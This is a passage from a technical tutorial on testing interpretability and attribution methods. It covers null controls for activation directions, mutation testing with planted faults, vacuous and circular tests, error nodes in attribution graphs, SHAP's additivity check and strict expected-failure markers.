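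The third row, from Llama-3.2-3B, was the strongest case. Eftekharizadeh compared the model's activations on pairs of prompts that differed only in the option the expert named, and fitted a direction for each change of option. Removing the part of the activation along that direction had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, but the confidence interval excluded zero.

One null was a random direction with the same overall statistics as the activations. The cue direction had a clearly larger effect than this null in all three runs, each with a different random seed. Many papers would have used only this null. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each training question and fitted directions in the same way as the cue direction. These directions couldn't encode which option the expert had named, but they reproduced most of the cue direction's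 effect. The result therefore failed the rule fixed in advance, which allowed at most 50%, including the uncertainty in the estimate.

A plausible explanation is that the scrambled fit still uses real differences between pairs of prompts, so its directions tend to lie where activations vary when the cue changes, unlike most random directions. If so, much of the effect comes from editing that general region of the activations, and little depends on which option the cue named.

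The scrambled null is imperfect because scrambling changes which pairs of options appear together in the training data, so the two fits differ in more than the meaning of the labels. Eftekharizadeh calls it a stress test for this reason. It is still a much better comparison than a random direction, and it requires only one more fit.

### Comparing edits of the same size

Two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. If the activation is (3, 1), removing its component along (1, 0) changes it by 3, while removing its component along (0, 1) changes it by 1. The first edit might have more effect just because it is larger.

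Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits each intervention made. For the scrambled directions in Llama-3.2-3B, the median edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue direction's, so edit size doesn't explain why the scrambled directions had so much of its effect. The random directions made edits about 1.9 times as large as the cue direction's but had less effect.

The same measurement weakened the study's only positive result. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activation along the cue direction with its value under the other cue. This had about 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue itself, and the result passed every condition set in advance. But the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones.

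Suppose a scrambled direction had 30% of the cue direction's effect with an edit a third as large. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, an equal edit would have had 90% of the effect, and the cue direction would have failed. Nobody knows whether effects grow that way here. A new experiment with equal edits could show whether the cue direction passes.

Eftekharizadeh reported the result as a pass, along with the unequal edits, and didn't change the rule afterwards. That was right, because adding a condition after an unwelcome pass is as bad as dropping one after a failure. Equal edits would still leave another ambiguity. When the expert names a different option, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer the model is explaining, and either change could cause the effect.

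The Llama-3.2-1B results also show why the final test needs fresh questions. Removing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18% on the questions used to settle the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the final test questions, the effect was −0.06% and the interval included zero.

### Why a failed control means "not established"

When a claim fails its control, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion that it is "not established", which does not mean the opposite is true. The scrambled labels showed that one direction, at one position in the model, gave no good evidence that explanations use the cue. The model could still use the cue through another direction, a nonlinear code or components that nobody tested.

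This rule still refutes the argument that a high R² shows use of the cue, so it doesn't protect a favoured claim from all refutation. A researcher can also make a narrower claim of absence if the measurements are precise enough. In Qwen3-1.7B, the estimated effect of removing the cue direction was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.29% to 0.30% of the effect of changing the cue. If the researcher had set a margin of 1% in advance, this would support the claim that removing that direction has a negligible effect on the next word, but not the claim that the explanation ignores the cue, because the model may carry the same information in several places.

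In that case, the ratio between the null's effect and the cue direction's effect is also useless, because it divides by almost zero. Eftekharizadeh therefore first checks whether there is an effect to explain, and compares it with the nulls only if there is.

The strength of a negative result also depends on what the test could have detected. Earlier in the project, with a different kind of cue, the same attribution procedure found that 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer. This positive control shows that the procedure can detect a large effect on an answer. It is much weaker evidence that the procedure would detect a small effect on an explanation, which is what the study tested for.

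## Testing the tests with planted errors

A positive control shows that one procedure can detect one known effect. Mutation testing applies the same idea to a whole set of tests. A researcher plants a small fault in the program, such as a missing minus sign, and runs the tests to see whether any fail. The researcher then restores the program and repeats this with another fault. Testers call each faulty version a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails, and otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

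The method goes back to a 1978 paper by DeMillo and colleagues. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) names the two assumptions behind using small faults: programmers write nearly correct programs, and tests that reveal simple errors also tend to reveal complex ones.

Many planted faults survive even in well-tested software. In *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020) planted more than 15,000 faults in Facebook's code, and over half survived the company's unit, integration and system tests. They tried to avoid planting faults that the tests would probably catch, so the survival rate for ordinary faults may be lower.

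### Six faults in a small program

The function G = x₁² · x₂ + 5x₁ − 2x₂ has integrated gradients of (18, −2) at the input (2, 3) with a zero baseline, as worked out earlier. The table shows the results of three checks when we plant six faults in the program, one at a time. The total check compares the sum of the scores with the change in G, which is 16. The unused-input check runs the program on 5x₁ and requires a score of zero for x₂. The last check compares both scores for G with the exact values.

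| Planted fault | Scores for G | Total check | Scores for 5x₁ | Unused-input check | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two scores | (−2, 18) | Passes | (0, 10) | Fails | Fails |
| Multiply the scores by 1.1 | (19.8, −2.2) | Fails | (11, 0) | Passes | Fails |
| Drop the signs | (18, 2) | Fails | (10, 0) | Passes | Fails |
| Use the baseline (1, 1) in both the code and the expected total | (11.33, 0.67) | Passes | (5, 0) | Passes | Fails |
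| Use gradient times input for x₁ and give x₂ the remainder | (34, −18) | Passes | (10, 0) | Passes | Fails |
| Return Shapley values | (16, 0) | Passes | (10, 0) | Passes | Fails |

The total check kills two of the six mutants. The unused-input check kills one more, the swap. Comparing the scores with the exact values kills all six.

The exact comparison works this well because G is a good test function. On x₁ · x₂, the poor test case from earlier, the same comparison would miss three of the six planted errors: the swap, the dropped signs and the Shapley values.

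Running such an experiment takes little code. Here `ig` is the attribution function, which returns an array, and `checks` is a dictionary of functions that return `True` for a pass:

```python
def run_checks(attribute):
    return {name: check(attribute) for name, check in checks.items()}

assert all(run_checks(ig).values())      # correct code has to pass first

mutants = {
    "swap":  lambda f, x, base: ig(f, x, base)[::-1],
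    "scale": lambda f, x, base: 1.1 * ig(f, x, base),
    "signs": lambda f, x, base: abs(ig(f, x, base)),
}
for name, mutant in mutants.items():
    print(name, run_checks(mutant))
```

The assertion in the middle is necessary because a test that always fails would kill every mutant.

### Checks that cannot fail

The fifth fault in the table sets x₂'s score to the total minus x₁'s score. The two scores therefore always add up to 16, however wrong x₁'s score is.

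Other checks never run. Software testers call a passing test "rotten green" if it contains assertions that never execute. Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019), in *Rotten Green Tests*, searched 19,905 tests in mature projects written in Pharo and found 294 such tests, some at least five years old. *RTj* (2019) describes a similar tool for Java and reports 427 such tests. In one of its examples, the assertion applies to each item in a list that is always empty. In another, the assertions are inside an "if" whose condition is never true.

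The same fault is easy to write in a test of an attribution graph:

```python
strong = [e for e in edges if abs(e.weight) > 10]
assert all(abs(e.weight - e.measured) < 0.1 for e in strong)
```

If no edge has a weight above 10, `strong` is empty. Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list, so the test passes without comparing anything. Adding `assert len(strong) >= 20` before the second line would prevent this. An empty data file, or a filter that removes every prompt, causes the same problem.

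Formal verification, which mathematically checks every possible run of a design against a specification, has a long history of such results. The standard example is the requirement that a system eventually acknowledge every request. A system that never makes a request satisfies it vacuously. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues also reported that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

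One way to detect a vacuous pass is to replace part of the requirement with something false. If "every request leads to an acknowledgement" still passes after someone changes the second half to "2 + 2 = 5", there were no requests. The equivalent for the edge test above is to add 1,000 to every measured effect and confirm that the test fails.

A researcher can also delete a statement that rejects bad input and see whether any test fails. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this to his own program for checking evidence files. He could delete 75 of its 112 rejecting statements, one at a time, and every test still passed. Hill also cites a survey by Kupferman, who argues that vacuity and coverage checks are essentially the same because both repeat the verification on an altered input.

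A test may check a condition that is true of any output, such as that a cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 or that the program returned two finite numbers. These assertions catch crashes and undefined values, but all six faults in the table would pass them.

### Expected values that move with the fault

The fourth fault passes the total check because the test takes its baseline from the same setting as the code. When that setting changes to (1, 1), the sum of the scores and the expected total are both 12. If the test instead uses a fixed expected total of 16, worked out separately, the residual is −4 and the check fails. With this change, the total check catches three of the six faults instead of two.

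Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the effect of this mistake in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval whose width is twice their turning radius. One test required the width to be within 6% of an expected value, but it calculated that value with the simulator's own turning function and the aircraft's simulated speed. A planted fault changed a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% narrower. The expected width shrank by the same amount, so the test passed.

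Canedo then rebuilt the expected width from published procedures without changing the simulator. That module's tests now killed 21 of 46 mutants, up from 12. Replacing the simulated speed with the published one killed eight more mutants, and replacing the borrowed turning function killed one more. A test with its own formula can therefore still miss a fault if one of the formula's inputs comes from the faulty program.

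In the reverse experiment, Canedo made a sound test take its expected value from the code, and the test stopped detecting 4 of 19 mutants. He had recorded his predictions before each experiment. Sharing a value doesn't always weaken a test much, though. Canedo found six cases of it in 12 groups of tests, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants that the repairs recovered. All these figures come from one system whose author also wrote the tests, but the reason the errors cancel doesn't depend on who wrote the tests.

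More random inputs wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the fault changes both sides of the comparison on every input. The vacuity check wouldn't have exposed it either, because the test does compare real numbers. It fails when one side is replaced with a false value, so it appears to work. To expose the problem, the researcher has to plant the fault in the code that both sides use.

Tests written by language models often have expected values of this kind. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) paired generated tests with planted faults in the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. In 8.4% to 16.9% of the pairs, depending on the library, the test failed on the original code and passed on the faulty code. Such a test would fail if somebody repaired the fault. The test did the reverse, as a useful test should, in only 2.4% to 4.8% of the pairs. A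 researcher who asks a model to write tests for attribution code should therefore supply the reference values separately.

### Error nodes as a remainder

Attribution graphs include error nodes by design, to make up for what the transcoders miss. Suppose one coordinate of an MLP's output is 10. If the active features supply 9, the error node supplies 1. If an untrained transcoder's features supplied 0, the error node would supply 10. The total is 10 in both cases, so a check that the graph adds up to the model's activations would pass even if the features explained nothing.

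*Circuit Tracing* states that the corrected replacement model exactly matches the original model's activations and outputs on the prompt being studied, and that this doesn't guarantee the two models use the same mechanism. The match helps find bugs in the code that builds the graph, but reconstruction quality needs a separate score.

For the largest transcoders, the paper reports a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on an 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also gives two scores for how much a particular graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is stricter, because it measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the input tokens.

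The two scores can give different impressions of the same graph. For one example prompt, *Circuit Tracing* compares its cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, with ordinary ones that each write to a single layer:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably explains much of the gap. If 80% of every node's input comes from non-error nodes, a two-step path back to the input avoids errors 64% of the time, but a four-step path only 41%. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

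Researchers usually publish a pruned graph, which leaves out less influential nodes, so the scores should describe that version. On one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes, and the completeness score was 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes, and the score was 0.70 when the omitted nodes were counted as errors.

An average score can also hide individual failures. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, even though the graph's arithmetic added up as exactly as on any other prompt.

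We can quickly test any such score by planting an error. If we replace the trained transcoder with a random one and rebuild the graph, the accounting check should still pass, but the reconstruction score should get much worse. If the score doesn't get much worse, it isn't measuring reconstruction.

### Finding the smallest error a test detects

A test that catches a 10% error may miss a 1% error. To find its detection limit, we can shrink a planted error until the test passes. Take F = x₁² · x₂, whose scores should add up to 12, and a total check with a tolerance of 0.05:

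| Planted scale error | Residual | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.192 | Fails |
| 0.8% | 0.096 | Fails |
| 0.4% | 0.048 | Passes |

The exact limit is 0.05/12, or about 0.42%, so a researcher who reports that the total check passed can add that it would have missed any smaller scale error.

The limit can differ by direction, so it's worth planting errors that make the scores too large as well as errors that make them too small. With 10 steps, the midpoint rule gives a total of 11.97 on F even when the code is correct. Scores that are 0.2% too small then fail, but scores up to 0.67% too large pass because the planted error and the midpoint rule's own error partly cancel.

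The size of error a check can detect also depends on the kind of fault. The total check misses a swap of two scores, however far apart they are. It also misses scale errors of any size when the correct total is zero, as in the earlier example of x₁³ − x₂³.

If a method uses random sampling, the test will catch the same planted error on some runs and miss it on others. Suppose the totals for F vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.02. A scale error of 0.42% puts the average at the edge of the tolerance, so the test detects it half the time. The error has to reach about 0.69% before the test detects it 95% of the time. For these methods, the report should give the detection rate along with the size of the error.

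### Planting errors in claims and models

We can also plant an error in a claim by changing the claim and keeping the data. Our invented claim from earlier was that replacing an attention head's output lowers the gap between two capitals' scores by at least 1.0. Suppose the measured fall has a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.5. We could change the claim to say that the replacement raises the gap by at least 1.0, or that it lowers the gap by at least 10. A check that only tests whether the effect differs significantly from zero accepts all three claims. A check that compares the interval with the stated direction and threshold accepts only the original.

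We can also keep the claim and change the model. If someone says that attributions reveal when a classifier relies on the background, we can train one to rely on it and see whether the verdict changes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of defect in image classifiers. For the first, they placed every bird in the training images on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. To confirm that the network had learned to use the backgrounds, they showed it backgrounds without animals, which it classified with 97% accuracy. They then compared the attributions from 15 method variants against two masks that marked the background.

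The attributions matched one mask well, with structural similarity between 0.78 and 0.98. But Adebayo and colleagues had weighted this mask by each method's own attribution for the background alone, and the weighting itself produced part of the agreement. A method that only outlined the background's edges would also have matched it. With the unweighted mask, 13 of the variants scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Random maps scored almost zero. The evidence that most methods respond to the background is reasonable, but weaker than the first scores suggest.

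For the second defect, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. The attributions for a mislabelled image looked much like those from a network that had seen the right label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. The researchers concluded that the methods might be ineffective for finding wrong labels. That may be right, but the network may not have learned every flipped label, and an unchanged attribution would be correct for any image whose flipped label it hadn't learned. Its training accuracy was 93.2%. If that figure counts the flipped labels as the right answers, the network got 6.8% of the training images wrong, which could include up to two thirds of the mislabelled ones.

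The third defect, random weights in the upper layers, gave much the same result as the 2018 sanity checks. The fourth defect was a network used on the wrong kind of image. Attribution maps for pictures of clothes looked similar whether the network had been trained on clothes or on ordinary photographs, so a person looking at them could easily have missed the defect. For most methods, however, the two networks' pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated.

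The study also tested people's verdicts. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it. These are the median ratings for three conditions:

| Attribution method | Normal model | Relies on background | Trained with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
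| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for the normal model and the one that relied on backgrounds. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The researchers note that people may rely less on predictions when they don't know the subject as well as they know dogs.

The models in these experiments are now outdated, but the method still applies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, described earlier, uses it on newer tools by deliberately damaging autoencoders. In the 2020 tests, every training image of a bird had the same kind of background, which is about as strong as such a defect can be. Repeating the test with 90%, 70% and 60% of the birds on sky would show how strong the defect has to be before the attributions reveal it.

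### What a mutation score does not measure

A mutation score depends on the chosen faults as well as on the tests. The total check killed two of our six mutants, or 33%. If we add four mutants that multiply the scores by 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, the same check kills six of ten, or 60%. *Search-Based Generation of Undetected Quantum Circuit Mutants* (2026) warns that duplicate mutants can inflate a mutation score in this way. Canedo found this in his own results, where the eight mutants recovered through the speed repair were similar enough to count as one.

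Equivalent mutants, which are code changes that don't affect the code's behaviour, lower the mutation score because no test can detect them. For example, adding a constant to a function before taking its gradient leaves the gradient unchanged. Testers usually have to identify these mutants by hand and exclude them from the score.

Tests can expose planted faults through crashes, even without assertions. Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, planted about 51,000 faults in Java programs. Running the test inputs caused crashes that exposed 20,500 of them. Assertions from EvoSuite, an established tool, caught another 9,814, and assertions from TOGA, the neural system under study, added 105. In attribution code, many planted faults will produce arrays of the wrong shape and crash. Running the tests once without assertions shows how many faults are exposed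 by crashes alone, and subtracting that number from the total caught gives the number that only the assertions catch.

Researchers disagree about how well the mutation score predicts the detection of real faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that the score correlates with detection, while *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) cites a finding that the correlation weakens sharply after controlling for the number of tests. According to *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018), detection improves significantly only when the score is already high, so a rise from 30% to 50% may do little to improve detection.

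Who chooses the faults also matters. Canedo had already tested each of his checks against a fault he picked by hand, but this hadn't revealed the shared expected values, because he overlooked the same things when choosing the faults as when writing the checks. Automatic tools avoid this problem, but they make only simple changes to the code and wouldn't produce a fault like returning Shapley values under the name of integrated gradients. For attribution code, I would use both hand-picked and automatic faults, and add every real bug the project has already fixed.

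Even a perfect score doesn't show whether integrated gradients is the right quantity for the claim, because all the planted faults are departures from integrated gradients. The list of surviving mutants is usually more useful than the score. Each survivor is either equivalent to the original program or an error that the current tests miss, in which case a researcher can write a new test to catch it.

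## Tests that build in a known discrepancy

A test that detects a fault can lose that ability if someone changes the test instead of the code. In the earlier example, the right-endpoint rule with 10 steps gave F = x₁² · x₂ a total of 13.86 instead of 12. That residual of 1.86 fails a completeness test with a tolerance of 0.05, as it should. Suppose the researcher knows about the problem but has a deadline, and wants all the tests to pass again. There are four common ways to do this:

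1. Assert that the residual equals 1.86.
2. Accept any residual smaller than 2.
3. Change the expected total from 12 to 13.86.
4. Skip the test.

The table shows each test's result after two later changes, made separately. In the first, a colleague fixes the integration by switching to the midpoint rule. In the second, the right-endpoint rule stays and a new coding error multiplies every score by 0.9.

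| Test | After the repair (total 11.97) | After the new error (total 12.47) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, residual within 0.05 | Passes | Fails |
| Residual equals 1.86 | Fails | Fails |
| Residual smaller than 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Expected total is 13.86 | Fails | Fails |
| Skipped | No result | No result |

A test that asserts a residual of 1.86 and a test that expects 13.86 will both fail when someone repairs the code. That person may then conclude that the repair broke something and undo it. Expecting 13.86 is more misleading, because it appears where a reader would look for a reference value. A required residual of 1.86 at least gives the reader a reason to ask why it isn't zero.

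With the loose tolerance, the test passes after the repair, but it also passes with the new error. Multiplying the scores by 0.9 lowers the residual from 1.86 to 0.47 because the two errors partly cancel, so the program looks more accurate with two faults than with one. The test would pass with any scale factor between 0.72 and 1.01.

A researcher who only claims that x₁ gets twice the credit of x₂ can test the ratio of the two scores strictly, because the integration error doesn't affect that ratio.

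### Recorded behaviour and specified behaviour

A test of recorded behaviour compares a program's output with what it returned in the past, so it detects later changes but not faults that were already present. A test of a specification detects existing faults as well as new ones, because it compares the output with what the program should return.

*TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a stack, a list from which a program removes the newest item first. In the example, the function that should remove an item does nothing. EvoSuite, which assumes the current code is correct, writes a test that adds one item, calls the faulty function and requires the stack not to be empty. The test would fail if somebody repaired the function.

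Tools that look only for crashes also miss the fault. Removing an item from an empty stack should raise an error, but the faulty function does nothing, so these tools find no crash.

Someone reading the recorded values may still notice a fault. Most programmers would question a stack that holds something after they add one item and remove it, but far fewer people would notice anything wrong with attributions of (9.24, 4.62).

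Mutation testing doesn't expose the problem either. For G = x₁² · x₂ + 5x₁ − 2x₂, the right-endpoint rule with 10 steps gives (19.24, −1.38) instead of the exact scores (18, −2). A test that used these wrong scores as its expected values would still detect all six faults planted in the previous section, because each fault changes the scores. It would therefore get the same perfect mutation score as a test that used the exact scores.

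### Expected values from a language model

A language model can suggest an expected value without running the code. This value may be a useful check if the model derives it from the definition of integrated gradients, but a model that works from the implementation may reproduce the fault.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this on code from 24 Java projects. They showed language models a method and a test, and asked whether the test's expected result was correct. The method was the original in one condition and contained a planted fault in another. The expected result was correct in both conditions, so a model judging by the intended behaviour should have accepted it in both. The table shows how often each model did so when the prompt included the whole class (the unit of code that contains the method).

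| Model | Original code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

All five models accepted the right answer less often when the code was wrong. In one case, a model rejected the correct value with the explanation that the method "is expected to return -2", which is what the faulty code returned.

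The low figures for some of the older models have another cause. When the researchers asked for reasons, the model often said that an assertion was correct but too vague to be useful. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers added in a later revision, gives a clearer result because it rejected only 8% of correct answers for the original code, compared with 35% when the code was faulty. It still accepted about two thirds of them when the code was faulty, so models don't always follow the code they see.

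The researchers also tried two other prompts with GPT-4o-mini. One warned that the code might contain bugs, and the other asked the model to summarise the method before judging. Neither made much difference. Replacing the descriptive names in developers' tests with names like "test0" and "var0" had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. The model can infer what the programmer intended from a name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath", regardless of what the code does.

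The study gives direct evidence only about how models judge expected results. When the models wrote their own, the code was always correct, so the pass rates of up to 77% don't measure how they handle faulty code. The models also rejected 77% to 96% of wrong answers for faulty code, but those answers came from failed attempts to describe the correct code, so there was no particular reason for them to match the planted faults. The rejection rates may not hold for wrong answers that agree with the fault, which are the most likely to get into a test suite.

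The 2026 study of generated Python tests from the previous section supports the same conclusion, since its tests rejected correct code and accepted faulty code more often than the reverse. In *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) studied models trained to predict whether a test should pass. On unfamiliar projects, an existing model, SEER, was right 86.7% of the time but detected only 3% of the failures. Only 9% of the cases were failures, so always answering "pass" would have been right about 91% of the time. Their own model detected 23% of the failures, and about one in six of its failure predictions was correct. They say this isn't good enough for dependable use.

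One remedy is to hide the implementation from the model. TOGA infers expected results from a method's signature and documentation, and Dinella and colleagues report that it found 57 real bugs in a Java benchmark, 30 of which the other tools they compared had missed. But in a later experiment by Hossain and colleagues, TOGA's assertions caught few planted faults that crashes and EvoSuite's assertions hadn't already revealed. For attribution code, the researcher can give the model the formula, the function and the inputs, then check its answer with a computer algebra system.

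### SHAP's additivity check

The SHAP library's additivity check shows how hard it is to keep a strict test in widely used software. For each prediction, the check adds the SHAP values to the model's expected value, which is its average output over the background data, and tests whether the sum equals the model's output. According to SHAP's documentation for the tree explainer, the check takes little time and "will catch potential unforeseen errors". It runs only when the user explains the model's raw output, so it does not cover explanations of probabilities.

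SHAP's *Release notes* record several changes to the check and one fault in the totals it examines:

| Release | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32.0 | November 2019 | Added the check to the tree and deep-network explainers |
| 0.34.0 | December 2019 | Fixed a tolerance that was too tight for tree models |
| 0.43.0 | October 2023 | Added the check to the PyTorch version of the deep-network explainer, on by default |
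| 0.47.1 | March 2025 | Fixed another problem with tight tolerances, and a failure from integer overflow |
| 0.52.0 | May 2026 | Fixed wrong totals for some XGBoost models with several classes |

Loosening a tight tolerance is reasonable when it rejects correct values because of rounding. It would be a poor remedy for overflow, because the error is so large. An unsigned 32-bit integer can't exceed 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to that value gives 0.

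The XGBoost problem was a fault in the explanations. XGBoost models can start from a separate base score for each class, and the GPU explainer didn't preserve those scores, which shifted the totals. Widening the tolerance enough to pass the check would have hidden the fault.

The maintainers show their reasoning most clearly in an error message in *deep_tf.py*, an older version of SHAP's TensorFlow code. They write that a mismatch could come from rounding or from an operation in the network that SHAP doesn't fully support, and they ask users to report it if it is significant compared with the scale of the model's outputs.

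That is good advice, but the check ignores the scale and requires every difference to be below 0.01. Just above 131,072, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.016 apart, so for a model with outputs that large, a difference of one rounding step would fail the check. The check is also a Python assertion, which Python ignores when run with the `-O` option. SHAP 0.33.0 avoids this in the tree explainer by replacing assertions with exceptions.

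SHAP's documentation describes the values from its deep-network explainer as approximate. The underlying method, DeepLIFT, can divide credit differently from exact Shapley values, but its scores should still add up to the right total, so the approximation doesn't justify a large mismatch in that total.

The developers of one project that uses SHAP turned the check off in some of their tests after it failed. They linked the failure to a known SHAP bug, noted that the values might now be inaccurate, and described the change as "for now". Their tests could still detect a crash, but this check would no longer warn them of wrong totals, even those unrelated to the bug.

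### Telling rounding from a fault

The size of a residual alone doesn't identify its cause. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the genomics library tangermeme, explains a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. DeepLiftShap needs special gradient rules for non-linear layers, and the library keeps a list of the layers that need them. The library treats any non-linear layer missing from the list as linear and returns wrong attributions.

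The network has two outputs, and the tutorial attributes each one relative to 20 reference sequences:

| Calculation | Size of the residuals | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Total count, with tangermeme | At most 0.0000002 | Rounding |
| Total count, with the Captum library and a correction for DNA letters | 2.3 to 3.8 | Captum measured the residual after the correction |
| Position-by-position profile | 0.66 to 1.40 | A non-linear layer was missing from the list |
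| Profile, after adding the layer to the list | About 0.0000001 | Rounding |

The residuals were larger for the false alarm than for the real fault. Both libraries gave the same attributions for the total count, but Captum calculated its residuals after applying the correction, which breaks completeness. Without the correction, Captum's residuals were as small as tangermeme's. A researcher who had set the tolerance at 4 to avoid the false alarm would also have accepted the faulty profile attributions.

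By default, tangermeme calculates residuals before making the correction and shows a warning if they are too large. The calculation continues after the warning, so an automated test should treat the warning as a failure.

Repeating a calculation in double precision helps identify rounding errors. Double precision keeps 29 more binary digits than single precision, which makes them about 500 million times smaller. If a residual of 10⁻⁷ comes from rounding, it should almost vanish. The residuals from the missing layer would stay near 1.

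Rounding differences can cause large errors when explaining a decision tree. Suppose a tree sends inputs up to 0.1 to the left, where it predicts 0, and larger inputs to the right, where it predicts 50. In single precision, the computer stores 0.1 as roughly 0.1000000015. If the model converts its input to single precision but compares it with a double-precision threshold, an input of 0.1 goes right. An explainer that keeps the input in double precision sends it left and explains a prediction of 0 instead of 50. The right fix is to use the same precision in both programs, because raising the tolerance to 50 would make the check useless.

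### Keeping the true requirement

A researcher who can't repair the code immediately can still keep a useful test. For the right-endpoint rule, this takes five steps.

Here, the step-count test from the numerical checks points to the integration rule as the cause of the residual, because the residual shrinks with more steps and nearly vanishes under the midpoint rule.

**Predict the size of the discrepancy and test the prediction.** The formula from the numerical checks gives a residual of 18/m + 6/m² for m steps. Each score is too large by the same proportion, so we can predict both:

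(8, 4) · (1 + 1.5/m + 0.5/m²)

A test can compare this prediction with the program at several step counts. Here `ig_right(m)` returns the two scores for F with m steps:

```python
import numpy as np
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("m", [10, 20, 40])
def test_right_endpoint_error(m):
    predicted = np.array([8, 4]) * (1 + 1.5/m + 0.5/m**2)
    assert np.allclose(ig_right(m), predicted)
```

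This test does not contain the number 1.86. If a new error multiplies the scores by 0.9, the test fails at every step count. The test also detects swapped scores, which a test of the total would miss.

Trained networks have no such exact formula, but we can often estimate the integration error. Let g′(t) be the slope of the output along the line from baseline to input. Over each short step, the right-endpoint rule uses the slope at the end, which exceeds the average by about half the slope's rise during that step. Adding these errors over the whole line gives

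residual ≈ (g′(1) − g′(0)) / 2m

This estimate needs only the gradients at the input and the baseline. For F, these are 36 and 0, so the estimate with 10 steps is 1.8, close to the true value of 1.86. On a smooth model, the gap between the estimate and the measured residual should shrink by a factor of about four when the number of steps doubles. If the gap levels off instead, integration error doesn't fully explain the residual.

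**Mark the true requirement as a strict expected failure.** In pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, the "xfail" marker means that a test should fail for now. By default, pytest merely notes it if the test unexpectedly passes. With `strict=True`, an unexpected pass makes the whole test run fail:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, raises=AssertionError,
                   reason="right-endpoint rule overestimates the total")
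def test_completeness():
    assert abs(ig_right(10).sum() - 12) < 0.05
```

When a colleague switches the function to the midpoint rule, the residual becomes −0.03 and this test passes. That triggers an alarm, which is the cue to remove the marker and leave an ordinary completeness test. Without the `raises` setting, a crash caused by a missing file would also count as the expected failure.

An expected failure alone would miss the new scale error, because a residual of 0.47 still fails the completeness test and pytest reports that failure as normal. The prediction test is therefore needed too. It will also fail after the repair, as the assertion of 1.86 did, so its name or a comment should state that it applies only to the right-endpoint rule and that whoever replaces the rule should delete the test.

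Strict expected failures work badly for tests with random results. If a flawed sampling method fails its test in 95% of runs, the strict marker will raise a false alarm in one run out of 20. Fixing the seed for that one test, or using enough samples to make the failure nearly certain, avoids this.

**Record who is responsible.** The alarm sounds only if the test starts to pass, so an expected failure can stay in the code for years if nobody works on it. A short record makes that less likely:

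| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Scores for F are too large by a factor of 1 + 1.5/m + 0.5/m² |
| Cause | The right-endpoint rule |
| Claims affected | The sizes of the scores, but not their ratio |
| Owner | The person who will replace the rule |
| Remove when | `test_completeness` passes |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 |

On the review date, the owner can repair the code, narrow the claims that depend on it, or set a new date and explain the delay. If the cause is still unknown, the researcher should record that and not describe the discrepancy as harmless.

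The text should state the discrepancy alongside the score, so that a reader who sees 9.24 also sees that the integration error makes it 15.5% too high.

### When to record behaviour

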